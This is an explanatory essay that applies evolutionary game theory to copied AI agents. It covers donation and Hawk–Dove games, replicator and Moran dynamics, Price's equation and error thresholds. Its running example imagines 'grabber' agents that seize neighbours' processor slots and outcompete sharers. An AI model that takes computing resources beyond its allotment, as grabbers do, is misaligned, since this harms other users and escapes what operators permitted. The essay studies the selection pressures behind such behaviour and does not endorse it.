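# Can cooperation survive selection among digital agents that copy themselves cheaply?

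## What are selection and a stable disposition in a population of copied agents?

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as answering customers, writing code or trading, with some independence. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from text. Unlike an animal, such an agent has no fixed body or single life, because its owner can copy it exactly, move it to another machine or restore it from a backup. Owners rarely copy every version of an agent at the same rate, and uneven copying changes the make-up of the population by the same logic as Darwin's natural selection. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study conflict between animals, offers a way to work out which behaviours last.

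Suppose a company runs 100 agents on one cluster of computers, in two versions. Sharers give processor time to neighbours with longer queues. Grabbers keep all their own time and take any other slot they can reach, including their neighbours'. Each week, the company divides the next week's 100 places between the versions in proportion to their total earnings. If the versions start with equal numbers, and each sharer earns 10 a week while each grabber earns 12, grabbers hold about 55 places after one week and about 86 after ten. Sharers become rarer even though nobody at the company decided against sharing and no agent changed its behaviour.

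Sharing and grabbing are dispositions here. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations, and copies inherit it. Fitness is the expected number of copies that an agent of a given type leaves in the next period. In the first week, fitness is about 0.91 for a sharer and 1.09 for a grabber.

### Three conditions, and what meets them

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. None of the principles depends on genes, so they carry over to software. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applied them to AI agents and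 loosened heredity to "retention", which requires only that a new version resemble the one before it, whether a developer copied the old version, customised it or trained the new one to imitate it.

What meets each condition depends on what someone copies.

| What someone copies | Source of variation | What the copy inherits | Why some leave more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Different models side by side; further training | Everything, if the file is intact | Firms run some models on more machines than others |
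| A prompt (the written instructions an agent works under) | People or models reword it | The text, whole or edited | Operators reuse the prompts of agents that do well |
| A running instance (a program in mid-task, with its memory) | Different inputs and chance in the model's output | Weights, prompt and accumulated memory | Operators duplicate some instances and shut down others |

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce and concludes that a model that merely copies its weight file "cannot evolve", because a perfect copy adds no variation. But selection can still act among models that already differ. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) draws on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that, without mutation, average fitness keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain.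 The company's cluster, for example, starts with two types and copies both perfectly, but this does not protect the sharers from being eliminated.

New variation in weights comes from further training. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism. It counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset), distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs) and the training of a successor as reproduction. On this view, a single training run is development, closer to the growth of an embryo than to selection. The distinction matters because a model can acquire a grabbing disposition during training without a population of rivals.

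Hintze also built very small models that copy themselves imperfectly. Each one emits a short program, which trains the next model. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies. Copying fidelity, the probability that a copy is identical to its original in the traits that matter, was therefore about 72%. Every alteration was lethal. One altered program, for example, saved its trained model under the wrong file name, so the next step of the cycle could not find it. When Hintze padded the program with comments that the computer ignores, one harmless error in a comment was passed on to all 20 of the mutant's children. Such copying errors are heritable variation in the full Darwinian sense, although most are fatal when the inherited text is nearly all code.

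An agent copied in mid-task passes on whatever it has learned, which animals mostly cannot do. If it learns on Monday how to seize a neighbour's slots, a hundred copies can have the same skill on Tuesday. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), selection among fixed types can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare, and inherited learning removes that dependence on the starting population.

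As for differences in reproduction, Harris defines an AI program's fitness as the computing resources that people allot to its descendants. The International Society for Artificial Life would call this explicit fitness, because an evaluator scores each candidate and sets its number of offspring, as a dog breeder does. Fitness is implicit when the number of offspring follows from how well an organism gathers resources and survives, as it would for an agent that rented servers with its own earnings. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) disagrees with the philosopher Maarten Boudry about how close AI systems are to uncontrolled evolution of this sort. All three conditions can hold under either kind of fitness.

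### Stable in the agent, stable in the population

A disposition is stable in a population if its share of the agents holds up while copying continues, even when a few agents of another type appear. This differs from stability in a single agent. Developers who test an agent usually want to know whether it keeps its disposition under pressure, such as in a long conversation or when a user argues against it.

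An experiment by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, shows how much selection and a stable disposition can differ. Twenty agents ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and received another 100 units. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

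Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that charged for mistakes, and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for tokens. In eight of the ten runs with a charge on tokens, a single lineage (one founding agent and its descendants) ended up as the entire population. No agent adapted, so the changes in accuracy came entirely from which prompts were copied. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, and each kept the same prompt from its first round to its last.

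Rewording alone might have caused some of this, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs, that rise could have been chance. If rewording does push prompts in some direction, it seems to push them towards careful work, so the collapse to 10% is hard to explain by anything but selection.

These agents never dealt with one another, however, so each agent's success depended only on its own prompt and the market's rule. A sharer's success also depends on its neighbours, because it receives as well as gives among other sharers but only gives among grabbers. The company example left this out by fixing earnings at 10 and 12. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, used game theory for cases like this, in which a type's fitness depends on which other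 types are around and how common they are. He also thought the theory suited animals better than people. Applying it to people requires putting money, injury and death on a single scale of preference, whereas every outcome for an animal can be measured by its contribution to reproduction. Copied agents also have a common measure, since a payoff is whatever adds to the number of copies.

### Giving and taking

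The grabber in the example has two separate failings. It gives nothing away, and it takes what belongs to others. An agent is cooperative if it gives something up to provide a larger benefit to another agent. It is peaceful if it does not take resources by force or theft when it could. An agent that runs its own jobs in its own slots and ignores its neighbours' queues is peaceful but not cooperative. If it also accepts time that others donate, it is a defector, meaning an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without giving anything up itself. An agent can be a defector without ever seizing anything. Hendrycks's broader term "selfish" covers both failings and refers to behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended.

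Researchers study the two traits with different games. For cooperation the simplest is the donation game. Two agents meet, and each decides whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, as when an hour of idle processor time is worth three times as much to an agent with a backlog, the payoffs to the agent named in the left-hand column are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
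|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

A negative payoff means the agent leaves fewer copies than it otherwise would have. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, because the defector avoids the cost c. But two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators would get 2 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited, in that order. For the donation game, that means b > b − c > 0 > −c, which holds whenever c is positive and b exceeds c. If b were smaller than c, two cooperators would do worse than two defectors, so there would be no dilemma.

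The Hawk–Dove game deals with peacefulness. Two agents want the same rival resource, one that a user denies to others by using it, such as an hour on a particular processor. It is worth V. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove backs down from a fight. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the encounters: two Hawks fight until one wins and the other is injured, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Doves share. If the injury costs C and each Hawk has an even chance of winning, the average payoffs are:

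| | Partner is a Hawk | Partner is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

A Dove need not be generous. It pays nothing to help anyone, and simply doesn't fight.

### The test for stability

What does it take for a disposition to be safe once nearly everyone has it? Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, put the idea in words: an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no mutant can improve on once the whole population plays it. The exact definition comes from Maynard Smith's paper of 1974. Write E(X, Y) for the expected payoff to an agent that plays X against a partner that plays Y. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

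- E(I, I) > E(J, I); or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I), and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The reasoning assumes a well-mixed population, in which agents meet partners at random. When J is rare, nearly every partner is an I. If I does better than J against I, J declines. If they do equally well against I, the outcome depends on the few meetings with J, and J declines if I does better in those. Otherwise, J can at least persist, and if J does better against I than I does, J invades, meaning that it grows from a few copies.

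A population of Doves fails this test, because each Dove gets V/2 while a lone Hawk gets V. A population of Hawks also fails when the harm from an injury, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V, because each Hawk then averages (V − C)/2, which is below zero, while a lone Dove gets zero. In Memorial University's example, V = 2 and C = 10, and the population settles at 20% Hawks and 80% Doves. At that mix, Hawks and Doves both average 0.8, since a Hawk gets 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 and a Dove gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.

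The second line of the definition is needed when there is a tie. An agent that plays Hawk one time in five at random is an example. Pure Hawks and pure Doves both score 0.8 against it, the same as it scores against its own kind, so the first line doesn't decide the matter. But the randomiser averages −0.8 against a pure Hawk, where another Hawk would average −4, and 1.2 against a pure Dove, where another Dove would get 1, so it satisfies the second line. Maynard Smith points out that a stable population can consist of fixed types in the right proportions or of identical agents that randomise. If the agents randomise, the population is steady although no member behaves the same way every time. The 80% share of Dove play depends on how much an injury lowers an agent's score, which may be quite different for an agent with a backup.

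Cooperation in the donation game does worse than peace, because no proportion of it survives. If everyone cooperates, each agent gets E(cooperate, cooperate) = 2, but a single defector gets E(defect, cooperate) = 3, so defection spreads. Universal defection meets the first condition for stability, because a defector gets 0 against a defector, while a lone cooperator gets −1. An agent that cooperates with probability q gets −q, which is also below 0 whenever q is above zero. Making the benefit larger does not help, because b is always more than b − c, and 0 is always more than −c.

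Defectors also do better in mixed populations. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3x − 1 on average from a meeting and a defector gets 3x. With 90% cooperators, these payoffs are 1.7 and 2.7, and with 10% they are −0.7 and 0.3. Defectors are ahead by 1 at every mix, so their share of the population keeps growing until the cooperators are gone.

Everyone's payoff also falls as cooperation disappears. The average, 2x, drops from 2 to 0, and the last defectors earn less than the first cooperators did. Selection doesn't prevent this because it depends on how well each type does relative to the others present at the same time, and cooperators never do better than the defectors around them. This result assumes that partners meet at random, meet only once, and cannot tell beforehand what the other will do.

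## How do researchers model such populations?

The payoffs of the donation game show that defectors gain on cooperators, but not how fast, how much chance can affect the outcome, or whether working programs would follow the same course. To find out, researchers write equations for very large populations, calculate probabilities for small ones, or build populations of programs and run them.

### Equations for large populations

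The replicator equation is about half a century old and still the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. It gives the speed at which each type's share of the population changes. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write it in this form:

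dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − ⟨π⟩)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, πᵢ is its payoff and ⟨π⟩ is the average payoff in the population. A type that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less declines. If the only types are cooperators, with share x, and defectors, the equation becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

In the donation game with c = 1, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector whatever the mix of the two, so the last bracket is always −1. Starting from 90% cooperators, the first change is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, which leaves 81%. The next is −0.81 × 0.19, or about −0.15, which leaves 66%, and further steps give 43%, 19% and 3%. Time runs continuously in the equation, and the exact solution falls more slowly, to 77%, 55%, 31% and 14% over the first four units of time. A larger benefit b would not slow the decline, because b cancels out of the equation.

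Traulsen and Hauert point out that the equation holds both when individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and when they imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. It could therefore describe a scheduler that duplicates running instances, or operators who copy one another's prompts.

The equation makes the strong assumptions that the population is large enough for luck to average out, that partners meet at random, and that copies are exact. It also assumes that no new types arise, so a type that dies out never returns.

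Tarnita and Traulsen object to another assumption of the replicator equation, that fitness differs only because of the game, so all types would multiply equally fast if they never met anyone. They compare the equation with a model from ecology in which each type also has its own growth rate. In one of their examples, the types' effects on each other are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma: −3 for a cooperator among cooperators, −5 for a cooperator among defectors, 1 for a defector among cooperators and −4 for a defector among defectors. If both types grow at rate 1 when alone, defectors settle at a density of 1/4, where crowding cancels their growth (1 − 4 × 1/4 = 0). A rare cooperator then grows at 1 − 5 × 1/4 = −0.25 and dies out, as the replicator equation predicts.

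But if the cooperators' own growth rate is 1.5, a rare cooperator grows at +0.25 and invades. The two types then coexist, with cooperators at about 18% of the population. An agent might have such an advantage because it uses less memory and takes fewer resources to copy. The correction matters only when something limits population size. If the population grows without bound, the effects of the game outweigh the difference in growth rates and the replicator equation holds again.

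### The odds in small populations

A cluster of 100 agents is small enough for chance to affect which types spread. Such a population can be described with the Moran process, a classic model from population genetics. At each step, one agent is copied and another, chosen at random, is removed, so the population size stays constant. An agent's probability of being copied is proportional to its fitness. Without mutation, the process ends only when one type has taken over the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

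The fixation probability is the chance that a type with a single member eventually takes over the population. If payoffs have no effect on copying, each of the N agents is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population, so the chance is 1/N, or 1% for 100 agents. Researchers use 1/N as a neutral benchmark. Selection helps a type whose chance is above 1/N and hurts one whose chance is below it.

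A second model replaces birth and death with imitation. In Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, one agent compares its payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

Under the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics, an agent copies another's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference between their payoffs. The parameter β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the payoffs. If the other agent's payoff is higher by 1, the probability is 73% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 10. At any finite β, agents sometimes copy a strategy that does worse than their own. An operator who copies a colleague's prompt after a quick look at its results might make the same mistake.

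When one type's payoff advantage d is the same at every mix, Traulsen and Hauert give its fixation probability under the Fermi rule as

(1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−βdN))

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, a cooperator's advantage is d = −1 − 3/99, or about −1.03. The small extra loss arises because no agent meets itself, so each cooperator has one cooperator fewer to meet than a defector has. At β = 0.01, the formula gives a lone cooperator a 0.57% chance of taking over. The same calculation for other strengths of selection gives:

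| Strength of selection (β) | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over | Chance that a lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 9.8% |
| 1 | practically zero | 64% |

At β = 0.01, a payoff gap of 1 moves the chance of imitation only from 50% to 50.25%, yet this nearly halves a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population. The same bias matters far more in larger populations. Among 1,000 agents, a lone cooperator's chance is roughly one in two million, compared with one in a thousand if payoffs had no effect. Cooperators can also survive by luck. Even at β = 1, a lone defector fails to take over 36% of the time, usually because it disappears while it is still rare.

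Papers use different criteria for whether selection favours cooperation. *Public goods games on any population structure* requires only that a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of N individuals exceed 1/N, which is its chance without selection. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* also requires a lone defector's chance to be below 1/N. The stricter test is more useful here because in some games both chances exceed 1/N, so neither type is secure against the other.

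Under the replicator equation, the earlier mix of 20% Hawks and 80% Doves lasts forever. In a finite population without mutation, one type must eventually die out. But Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the mix is stable for practical purposes.

### Populations of working programs

For both kinds of mathematical model, the researcher has to list the possible strategies in advance. In an executable population, the agents are running programs, and the researcher measures which ones spread. Strategies that nobody listed can appear. Fitness in these studies ranges from explicit, where the researcher imposes the scores and copying, to implicit, where it arises as the programs run.

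Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write strategies as computer code and let the programs play games in groups. The programs chose their own moves, but a formula fixed the payoffs and the Fermi rule determined who copied whom. A user who imitated another adopted that user's choice of model and instruction (to act selfishly or for the group), then drew a new program from the matching pool. Imitation therefore spread a way of obtaining a strategy, and the code could change with every copy.

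In Avida, a widely used system for digital evolution, programs copy themselves instruction by instruction. They get extra processor time by completing tasks that the researcher has chosen, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to evolution. Its programs have to evolve their own copying code, and running code, stealing and copying all draw on one store of energy, so a program that steals can run out before it has reproduced.

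When payoffs and copying are set by rules outside the system, the researcher knows exactly why a type spread, but nothing an agent does can disrupt the copying process. An agent that grabs resources and crashes the shared cluster still receives its full quota of copies, because the rule depends only on its score. When copying happens inside the system, such damage can limit the agent that causes it, but it is harder to tell which feature of the system produced the result. Even then, the researcher makes some of the choices. Jha and colleagues, for example, decided that a thief would gain only 80% of the energy its victim lost.

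### How the copying rule can change the result

Researchers who impose copying from outside must choose a rule for turning scores into copies. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, tested whether this choice affects cooperation. Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma and differed only in a gene that determined whether they cooperated or defected. The researchers also controlled assortment, the tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than by chance. With probability r, an agent's partner used the same strategy, and otherwise the partner was a random member of the population.

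They compared several rules. Proportional selection gives each agent copies in proportion to its score. Truncation discards all but the best-scoring fraction of the population, and in its simplest version the survivors share the next generation equally. A tournament draws a few agents at random and copies the best of them. For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the conditions that Lichocki and colleagues derived are:

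| Rule | Cooperators can invade defectors if | Defectors can invade cooperators if | Result at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | r > 1/3 | r < 1/3 | Defectors take over |
| Truncation, best 80% | r > 0.8 | r < 0.2 | Whichever type is established stays |
| Truncation, best 50% | r > 0.5 | r < 0.5 | Defectors take over |
| Truncation, best 20% | r > 0.2 | r < 0.8 | Both types coexist |
| Tournament of two | r > 0.5 | r < 0.5 | Defectors take over |
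| Tournament of five | r > 0.2 | r < 0.8 | Both types coexist |

Under truncation selection in which only the best 20% of agents reproduce, each of those agents leaves five copies. When nearly everyone defects, most defectors earn 0 from one another. A rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r, earns 2 and ranks near the top. Otherwise it earns −1 and leaves no copies. On average it leaves 5r copies, which is more than one when r is above 0.2. When nearly everyone cooperates, a rare defector meets a cooperator with probability 1 − r and then ranks at the top. On average it leaves 5(1 − r) copies, which is more than one when r is below 0.8.

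Under simple truncation and in tournaments, only the order of the scores matters, so a larger benefit does not change how much assortment cooperators need. Under proportional selection, a larger benefit reduces the assortment they need. When partners meet at random (r = 0), cooperators cannot invade under any of these rules.

Lichocki and colleagues then simulated the rules in populations of 1,000 agents for 1,000 generations, starting with only defectors and repeating each condition 30 times. The results matched the predictions closely, and replacing agents one at a time in a Moran process gave much the same levels of cooperation. The researchers suggest that cooperation may arise more easily in harsh environments, since strict truncation lowers the assortment that cooperators need to get started. But harsh selection also makes full cooperation harder to keep. Under the strictest rules in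 the table, defectors can enter a cooperative population unless r is at least 0.8. The researchers set r by hand and did not examine what would produce it.

Companies often choose the copying rule. A company that divides machines among agents in proportion to their earnings uses the first rule in the table. The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, which copied only the most profitable agents, was closer to truncation. Two companies could run identical agents with the same payoffs and end up with different populations because their copying rules differ.

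### Controls to look for

A change in a population is not enough to show selection. The most direct check is a neutral condition, in which the researcher copies and removes agents regardless of their scores. This condition provides a baseline for the experiment, as 1/N does in the mathematics. Pilgrim and colleagues used random removals as a control of this kind in their market experiment.

A reader can sometimes work out the neutral result, the one expected if agents were copied at random, from a study's design. In one game used by Willis and colleagues, players decided whether to pay into a common fund. Mutation switched instructions equally often in either direction, so random copying would keep the average share of agents instructed to act for the group near 50%. The share ended at 40% in groups of four and 11% in groups of 64. Selection therefore worked against this instruction in both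 cases, though only slightly in the small groups.

Mutation can produce results that look like effects of selection. It can keep reintroducing a type that selection is removing, or break a complicated behaviour faster than selection can spread it. Lichocki and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when only the best 50% reproduced. Cooperation evolved at r = 0.46, although theory that ignores mutation predicts that it needs r above 0.5. Researchers can test for such effects by switching mutation off, introducing a few copies of one type and watching whether they multiply. Jha and colleagues seeded 1% of a random population with working copiers and, independently, 1% with the instruction for stealing. Thieves remained a minority, so the low level of theft in their main runs was not just a product of copying errors.

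A single run is weak evidence, however many agents it contains, because the agents share one history. If a lone defector fails to take over in one run, cooperation may look secure when the defector was merely unlucky, as it would be 36% of the time in the example above. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of independent runs, and Willis and colleagues made 100 for each game and group size.

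Researchers also need to vary group size and mixing, because a result for pairs who meet at random may not hold for large groups or for neighbours on a grid. They need to vary the strength of selection too. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Simulated people imitated one another by the Fermi rule, in which β sets the strength of selection, while some AI agents always rejected unfair offers. With 100 human receivers, one such agent was enough to make fair behaviour universal at β = 0.1, but it took about 58 at β = 100. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that, for some payoffs, even the ranking of strategies changes with the strength of selection.

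Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable, because the chance of copying a better performer depends on β multiplied by the payoff gap. Traulsen and colleagues added up an agent's payoffs over all its partners, which makes the gaps large. Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so their β of 1 gives at most a 73% chance of copying the better performer.

### What a model of copyable agents should include

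Biologists designed most of these models for organisms or for people who imitate one another. Researchers can learn more about software from a model that explicitly represents several factors the standard versions hold fixed.

The Moran process and the Fermi rule don't account for the resources needed to make a copy, and Tarnita and Traulsen's example shows how much a difference in growth rates can matter. In Jha and colleagues' simulated world, each program receives 24 units of energy per round, and an efficient copier needs 11 bytes of code, each of which uses one unit. Researchers can change those figures and see whether cooperation survives.

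Models should also match copying fidelity to what is being copied. The replicator equation assumes perfect copying, while Lichocki and colleagues flipped the gene in one copy per thousand. A single mutation rate cannot represent both copied weight files and reworded prompts.

A model should also specify whether an agent can tell that its partner is a copy of itself, and whether an agent restored from a backup counts as a survivor or as a new copy. The parameter r sets how often agents meet their own type, but it doesn't cover what they know about each other.

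Models represent resource limits through population size. When the size N is constant, each new copy replaces another agent, as on a computing cluster that is always full. A firm that can rent more machines can add copies without removing any until the money or hardware runs out. Results for constant populations may not apply to that case. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that at least one standard rule for when a rare type is more likely to take over than a neutral one may fail when population size fluctuates.

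## What does cheap and exact copying change?

A thousand copies of an agent's weights can all be identical to the original. Exact copying removes random change within a lineage, but it does not stop evolution or guarantee that a population of well-behaved agents will stay well behaved. One lineage can still leave more copies than another, which is how grabbers displaced sharers on the company's cluster.

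### Selection and transmission

The Price equation, named after the American scientist George Price, separates these two effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a form that can be written as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait of an agent, z̄ is the trait's average in the population and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An agent's relative fitness, w, is the factor by which its lineage's share of the population grows, so the average w is always 1. Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. The selection term is the covariance Cov(w, z), which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term is the average E(w Δz), which covers every systematic difference between copies and their originals.

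For the company, let z be 1 for a grabber and 0 for a sharer, so that z̄ is the grabbers' share. The population starts half and half, and average earnings are 11, so w is 12/11 for grabbers and 10/11 for sharers. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.5 × 12/11 − 1 × 0.5, about 0.045. Because the copies are exact, Δz is zero and so is the transmission term. The grabbers' share therefore rises from 50% to 54.5%, which rounds to the 55 places in the original example.

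If copying is unreliable and one in ten copies of a grabber turns out to be a sharer, the transmission term becomes −0.055. This slightly outweighs selection, so the grabbers' share falls to 49%. Exact copying would remove this accidental protection, along with the risk that sharers' copies might turn into grabbers.

Price showed that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. With two types, the variance is x(1 − x), where x is the grabbers' share. It is 0.25 when the types are equally common and about 0.01 when grabbers make up 99%, where selection adds less than 0.2 percentage points a week to their share. Selection stops only when the variance reaches zero, when no sharers are left.

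The equation is true by definition, and Gardner warns against treating it as a forecast. It can't predict whether sharers or grabbers earn more, because that depends on the game they play. But it does show that faithful copying alone is no reason to expect a stable population.

### Yudkowsky's argument from fidelity

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same equation to argue that some competing replicators would hardly evolve. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) responds to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue as long as resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that the strength of selection also matters. If agents barely differ, or their differences barely affect reproduction, the covariance is tiny.

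One of Yudkowsky's cases was a self-copying machine built from molecules. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed encrypting the building instructions so that a single altered bit would scramble the whole text when decrypted. A machine with altered instructions would then fail instead of working slightly differently. A fault in assembly might still pass from machine to machine without changing the instructions, but Yudkowsky expected such faults to make little difference. He imagined one that cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds.

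The machines would also soon run out of material. If one machine's descendants doubled every 1,000 seconds, there would be one machine for every atom in the Earth after about 166 doublings, or 46 hours. In that time, the faulty lineage would gain about one part in a million relative to the others. Once the material ran out, selection could continue only if machines kept being destroyed and replaced.

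Yudkowsky was asking what selection needs to build complex adaptations, which take many rounds of birth and death with faithful inheritance. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that a dramatic result may need only one step. If one machine loses the circuit that makes it stop copying, its descendants can multiply without limit, and no complex new structure has to evolve. The reader also noted that a type that is very rare at the start can eventually dominate.

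Grabbers are a case of this kind. They are already in the company's population, and they earn 20% more than sharers, a far larger difference than the fault in Yudkowsky's example produced. Software agents may also have the steady turnover that his machines lacked. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that a copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted digital mind, and they expect economic pressure to make this frequent. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that copying errors in well-protected weight files will produce skilled grabbers, but it doesn't apply to grabbers that someone has already built.

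His essay also points out a difficulty for cooperation. Selection depends on relative fitness, so a trait that saves a whole species does not become more common as a result. An agent that keeps the company's cluster from crashing saves the grabbers' places along with its own.

### Preserving values with error correction

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that digital technology could keep an institution's values unchanged for very long periods. They reason that advanced AI could make it possible to store complex values digitally, error correction could keep the record accurate, and storing it in many places could protect it from local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would then interrupt the institution's stability.

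Keeping several copies of a file and comparing them regularly can make lasting errors very rare. If each bit in a trillion-bit file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, a single unprotected copy would collect about a million wrong bits annually. If the owner instead keeps five copies, compares them once a year and resets every bit to the majority value, a bit goes permanently wrong only when it flips in at least three copies in the same year. The chance of that is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷ per bit each year, which means one lasting error in the whole file every 100,000 years. Seven copies would extend this to almost 30 billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which requires keeping them in different places, and that the program comparing them works correctly.

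The technical claim is convincing, but it concerns only the transmission term. An archive could hold a perfect copy of the last sharer while every machine in the company runs a grabber. Extinction is final under the replicator equation, whereas the company could restore sharers from the archive at any time. But if nothing else changed, the restored sharers would decline again for the same reason as before. For preserved values to stay in force, someone must also control which agents run and prevent rivals from outgrowing the agents that hold those values, as a singleton (a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level) might.

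Protecting agents against change can also make them less competitive. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that machines with encrypted instructions would have to spend effort decrypting them and could not adapt to new threats, so less restricted designs might eventually replace them. Decryption probably adds little overhead for most software. The inability to adapt is a more serious objection, because an institution that refuses every change to its agents may compete with others that update theirs weekly.

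### How accurate copying needs to be

Error correction can make copying almost perfect, but selection can work with much less. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the minimum in the 1970s, in a theory of how early self-copying molecules could have kept their information. His error threshold, as *Viral quasispecies* defines it, is the highest mutation rate at which the fittest sequence can keep its dominance over its mutants. In the simplest version, the fittest or "master" sequence persists if

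(A_m / A_k) × q^ν > 1

where A_m is the copying rate of the master, A_k is that of its mutants, q is the probability of copying each digit correctly and ν is the number of digits. The fitness advantage multiplied by the probability of an error-free copy must exceed 1.

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, use a master that copies itself at rate 10, mutants that copy at rate 2 and a length of 20 digits. The master's advantage is therefore 5. In their simplest model, mutants never turn back into the master, and the equations give these results:

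| Accuracy per digit | Error-free copies | Advantage × error-free copies | Master's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 100% |
| 99% | 82% | 4.1 | 77% |
| 95% | 36% | 1.8 | 20% |
| 92.3% | 20% | 1.0 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 12% | 0.6 | Zero |

At 90% accuracy, the master still copies itself five times as fast as any mutant, but nearly nine in ten of its offspring are mutants. Tejero and colleagues argue that selection now favours the mutants, because their offspring are still mutants and so lose nothing through further errors. Many other writers describe this as the point where mutation overpowers selection.

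An agent type with a 10% advantage over its mutants needs a copying fidelity above 1/1.1, or about 91%, to avoid being displaced by them. Exact copies of weights easily meet this condition, but a prompt that a model rewords at every copy may not. The condition changes when every error is fatal, as in Hintze's tiny self-copying models, because the mutants then leave no copies to take over. At Hintze's copying fidelity of about 72%, a lineage would persist if each parent produced at least 1.4 offspring on average, counting failed copies.

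Accurate copying can only preserve an existing advantage. A sharer that earns less than a grabber has a ratio below 1 even when every copy is perfect.

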